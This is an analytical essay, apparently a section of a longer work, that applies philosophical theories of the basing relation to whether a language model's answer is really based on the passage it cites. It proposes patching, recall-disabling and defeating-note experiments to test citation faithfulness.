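On Marshall Swain's counterfactual theory, a belief can be based on a reason that did not cause it, provided the reason would have caused the belief if the actual causes had been absent and the person had still held the belief. Swain calls such a reason a pseudo-overdeterminant. In genuine overdetermination, both reasons are actual causes, and Swain counts the belief as based on both.

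Suppose the model recalls "Kampala" and the passage contributes nothing, but the model would have taken the name from the passage if recall had failed. On Swain's theory, the answer is still based on the passage. A researcher could test for this by disabling the recall components while the true passage is in the prompt. If the model still answers "Kampala" and patching traces the name to the passage, the passage was at least a backup source. If the model no longer answers "Kampala", the result is less clear, because Swain's condition concerns a case where the belief remains.

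Turri objects to Swain's theory with a baseball example. Curt Schilling pitches and wins the deciding game while Pedro Martinez sits in the clubhouse. Martinez would have pitched and won if Schilling had not, but he made no difference to this victory. Joseph Tolliver objects that the theory can reverse the direction of basing. A student measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period, the time it takes to complete a swing. Since she could also have calculated the length from the period, the theory seems to imply that her belief about the length is based on her belief about the period, although she measured the length first.

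Turri's objection seems decisive for citations, because readers want to know which source the model used, and the model did not use a passage that was only a backup.

### Lehrer's lawyer and the model that checks

Doxastic theories make basing depend on what a person takes to support the belief. Tolliver's version requires the person to believe that the reason is evidence for the belief, but does not require the reason to have caused it. Accepting the reason must also raise the person's estimate of how likely the belief is to be true, a condition intended to deal with the pendulum case.

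The case that divides causal and doxastic theories comes from Keith Lehrer. A lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone believes he committed an eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, and a reading leads him to believe that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then finds a complicated argument from the evidence that proves the client innocent, and he recognizes that it does. But the murders are so horrible that he badly wants the culprit to have been caught. The argument alone could never overcome this wish, so only his faith in the cards sustains his belief.

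Lehrer thinks the argument can still give the lawyer knowledge, so the lawyer's belief must be based on the argument even though the argument did not cause it. Alvin Goldman finds this unconvincing. He says that if the lawyer believes his client is innocent only because of the cards, it seems wrong to say that he knows this or is justified in believing it.

In the careful form of post-rationalization, a model answers "Kampala" from memory, checks the passage, and cites it because the passage agrees. This is much like the case of the cards, with memory in their place, though memory is a far better source. A causal theory implies that the answer is not based on the passage. A doxastic theory implies that it is, provided the model represents the passage as supporting the answer.

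A model might also represent a passage as supporting its answer regardless of what the passage says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ezekiel, a cult member who accepts whatever his leader tells him. The leader says that Ezekiel's belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, and Ezekiel agrees. It would be strange if all his other beliefs were now based on his belief in God. A model could be in Ezekiel's position if its instructions state that the supplied passages always contain the answer. To detect this, a researcher could change the passage to name Gulu, keep "Kampala" as the reply, and check whether the model still represents the passage as support.

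Keith Allen Korcz, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, combines the two approaches. On his theory, a belief can be based on a reason either because the reason causes it through the person's beliefs, reasons and inferences, or because the person has an appropriate belief that the reason is a good one. In the second case, both the reason and the original belief must help explain why the person believes the reason is good. The theory excludes Ezekiel but may include the model that checks its answer. Critics might call the combination ad hoc, but Korcz replies that people take account of evidence in both ways.

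Turri gives another objection to purely doxastic theories, using the example of Martin, who believes he has two good reasons to think that life exists elsewhere in the universe. Martin is exhausted from months on the academic job market and forms the belief for only one of these reasons. This is possible, so judging something to be a good reason is not enough to make it one's own reason. A model might similarly represent the passage as good support and still answer only from memory.

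Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, mentions a fourth kind of account, which appeals to what people would say if asked to defend their beliefs. A model that cites the passage has already named it as its reason, so under this account the citation marker would count as evidence for itself, and almost every citation would pass.

### Would the answer change if the support were defeated?

Dispositional theories start from how people revise their beliefs. Evans (2012), in *The problem of the basing relation*, begins by observing that beliefs "stand or fall with their bases". As Bondy roughly puts it, a person's belief is based on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason.

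The deletion test can mislead here too. If "Uganda" in the passage prompted the model to recall the answer, deleting the passage also removes that prompt and makes the answer less likely. A better test keeps the passage but undermines it as evidence, for instance by adding a note that the document's author assigned capitals to countries at random. The words "Kampala" and "Uganda" are still there, so prompted recall should be largely unaffected, but a model that relied on the statement as evidence should become less confident.

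The same test could reveal a weakness that patching would miss. Suppose a passage says that Velora is the capital of the invented country Ostrania, and patching shows a clear path from "Velora" in the passage to the answer. If the model gives the same answer just as confidently after reading the note that defeats the passage's support, it has copied the name without regard to whether the passage is good evidence. The passage's effect is causal and specific to the stated capital, but the model is not disposed to revise its answer when that support is defeated. The model's instructions also matter, because a model told to answer only from the document might report "Velora" without endorsing it.

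A language model's weights do not normally change during use, so a disposition to revise has to mean a pattern across separate runs. One changed answer is weak evidence of a stable disposition. The researcher would need to test many facts with several kinds of defeating note, such as a correction, a warning about the source, and a later document that replaces the first.

Overdetermined answers, which either of two sources would be enough to produce, are a problem for the rough formula because removing one source leaves the answer unchanged. The formula therefore implies that the answer is based on neither source, whereas under Swain's theory it is based on both if both are actual causes.

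The theories lead to different tests and disagree about the model that recalls its answer and then checks the passage:

| Theory | What the model needs | Most relevant test | Is a recalled and checked answer based on the passage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (Turri) | A non-deviant path from the stated fact to the answer | Patching with only the capital changed | No |
| Causal and doxastic (Ye) | A path that works because the model represents the passage as support | The same patching, with the representation intact and suppressed | No |
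| Counterfactual (Swain) | A passage that would have produced the answer in memory's place | Disabling recall while the passage stays | Yes, if the passage was in reserve |
| Doxastic (Tolliver) | A representation that the passage supports the answer | Finding the representation and checking that it follows the passage's content | Yes |
| Dispositional (Evans) | A stable tendency to revise when the support is defeated | Notes that discredit the passage, over many facts | No, if memory would keep the answer in place |

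### Can a language model base an answer on a reason?

All of these theories are about people. The usual causal analyses treat both the reason and the belief as mental states, but a passage is text and an answer is a string of tokens. One could object that if a model has no beliefs, it has nothing to base on a reason, and tests of its activations only trace causes.

Whether models have beliefs is disputed. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that some theories identify beliefs with internal representations and others with patterns of behavior, and that none is universally accepted. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a wide range of theories would allow beliefs in language agents, systems that use a language model to plan and act. It adds that psychofunctionalists, who look to how human minds in particular work, may disagree because these systems are so different internally.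 *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats the question as largely empirical and mentions inconsistent answers to different prompts as evidence against stable beliefs. For researchers who look for beliefs in activations, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Use is especially relevant to a doxastic test, since a probe may find a representation of support that plays no part in producing the answer.

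Philosophers have written little that applies basing directly to language models. The most explicit discussion is Chacón Sartori's *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026), which concludes that model outputs "systematically lack proper basing relations". He uses epistemic terms functionally, to describe measurable properties of outputs, and asks whether a model's actions flow from its explanations. His conclusion does not rest on a lack of consciousness.

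His evidence comes from two technical tasks. When a model chose ways to speed up compiled programs, 41 percent of its explanations matched what happened, while about 72 percent of its actions succeeded. When it adjusted the settings for training other models, 90 percent of its explanations were right, but only 60 percent of its actions worked. In one case, the model recommended a change it expected to reduce cache misses, which are delays in fetching data from memory. The program ran faster, but not because of fewer cache misses.

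These results show that correct explanations and successful actions do not always occur together, but they do not show that basing was absent. In Turri's example, the defendant is guilty, yet the juror's belief is based on a coin flip. Likewise, the model may have recommended the change because it "expected" fewer cache misses, and the change may have worked by luck. A correct diagnosis can also be the basis of a poor remedy. Showing that the recommendation was not based on the explanation would require altering the explanation and checking whether the recommendation stayed the same. The study also covers explanations and actions in two domains, so its results may not carry over to passages and answers.

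A functional notion of basing seems to be enough for judging citations. A reader who relies on a citation wants to know whether the passage's statement shaped the answer, and whether the answer would change if the passage turned out to be wrong. Experiments can address both questions without settling whether the model believes anything. *Against Coercion* (2026) similarly argues that a weak form of reasons-responsiveness (the capacity to think and plan in terms of reasons) is sufficient, and that current models arguably show some of it.

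Turri extends his account to machines that have no beliefs. If a coffee machine malfunctions and catches fire, and the fire happens to brew a perfect pot of coffee, the machine gets no credit, because the features that make it a coffee machine did not produce the coffee. We could likewise say that a system built to answer from documents bases its answer "Kampala" on the passage if that answer comes from the features that let the system use what documents state.

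Someone still has to decide which features those are. If they include the habit of recalling a capital whenever a country is mentioned, the chain through "Uganda" counts as basing, and Ye's objection about Joe applies again. They could instead include only processes that respond to the stated capital, the country it belongs to, and any sign that the statement is unreliable. That is a choice about what citations are for. Once someone has made it, researchers can use the changed passages and the discrediting notes to test whether a model meets the chosen standard.
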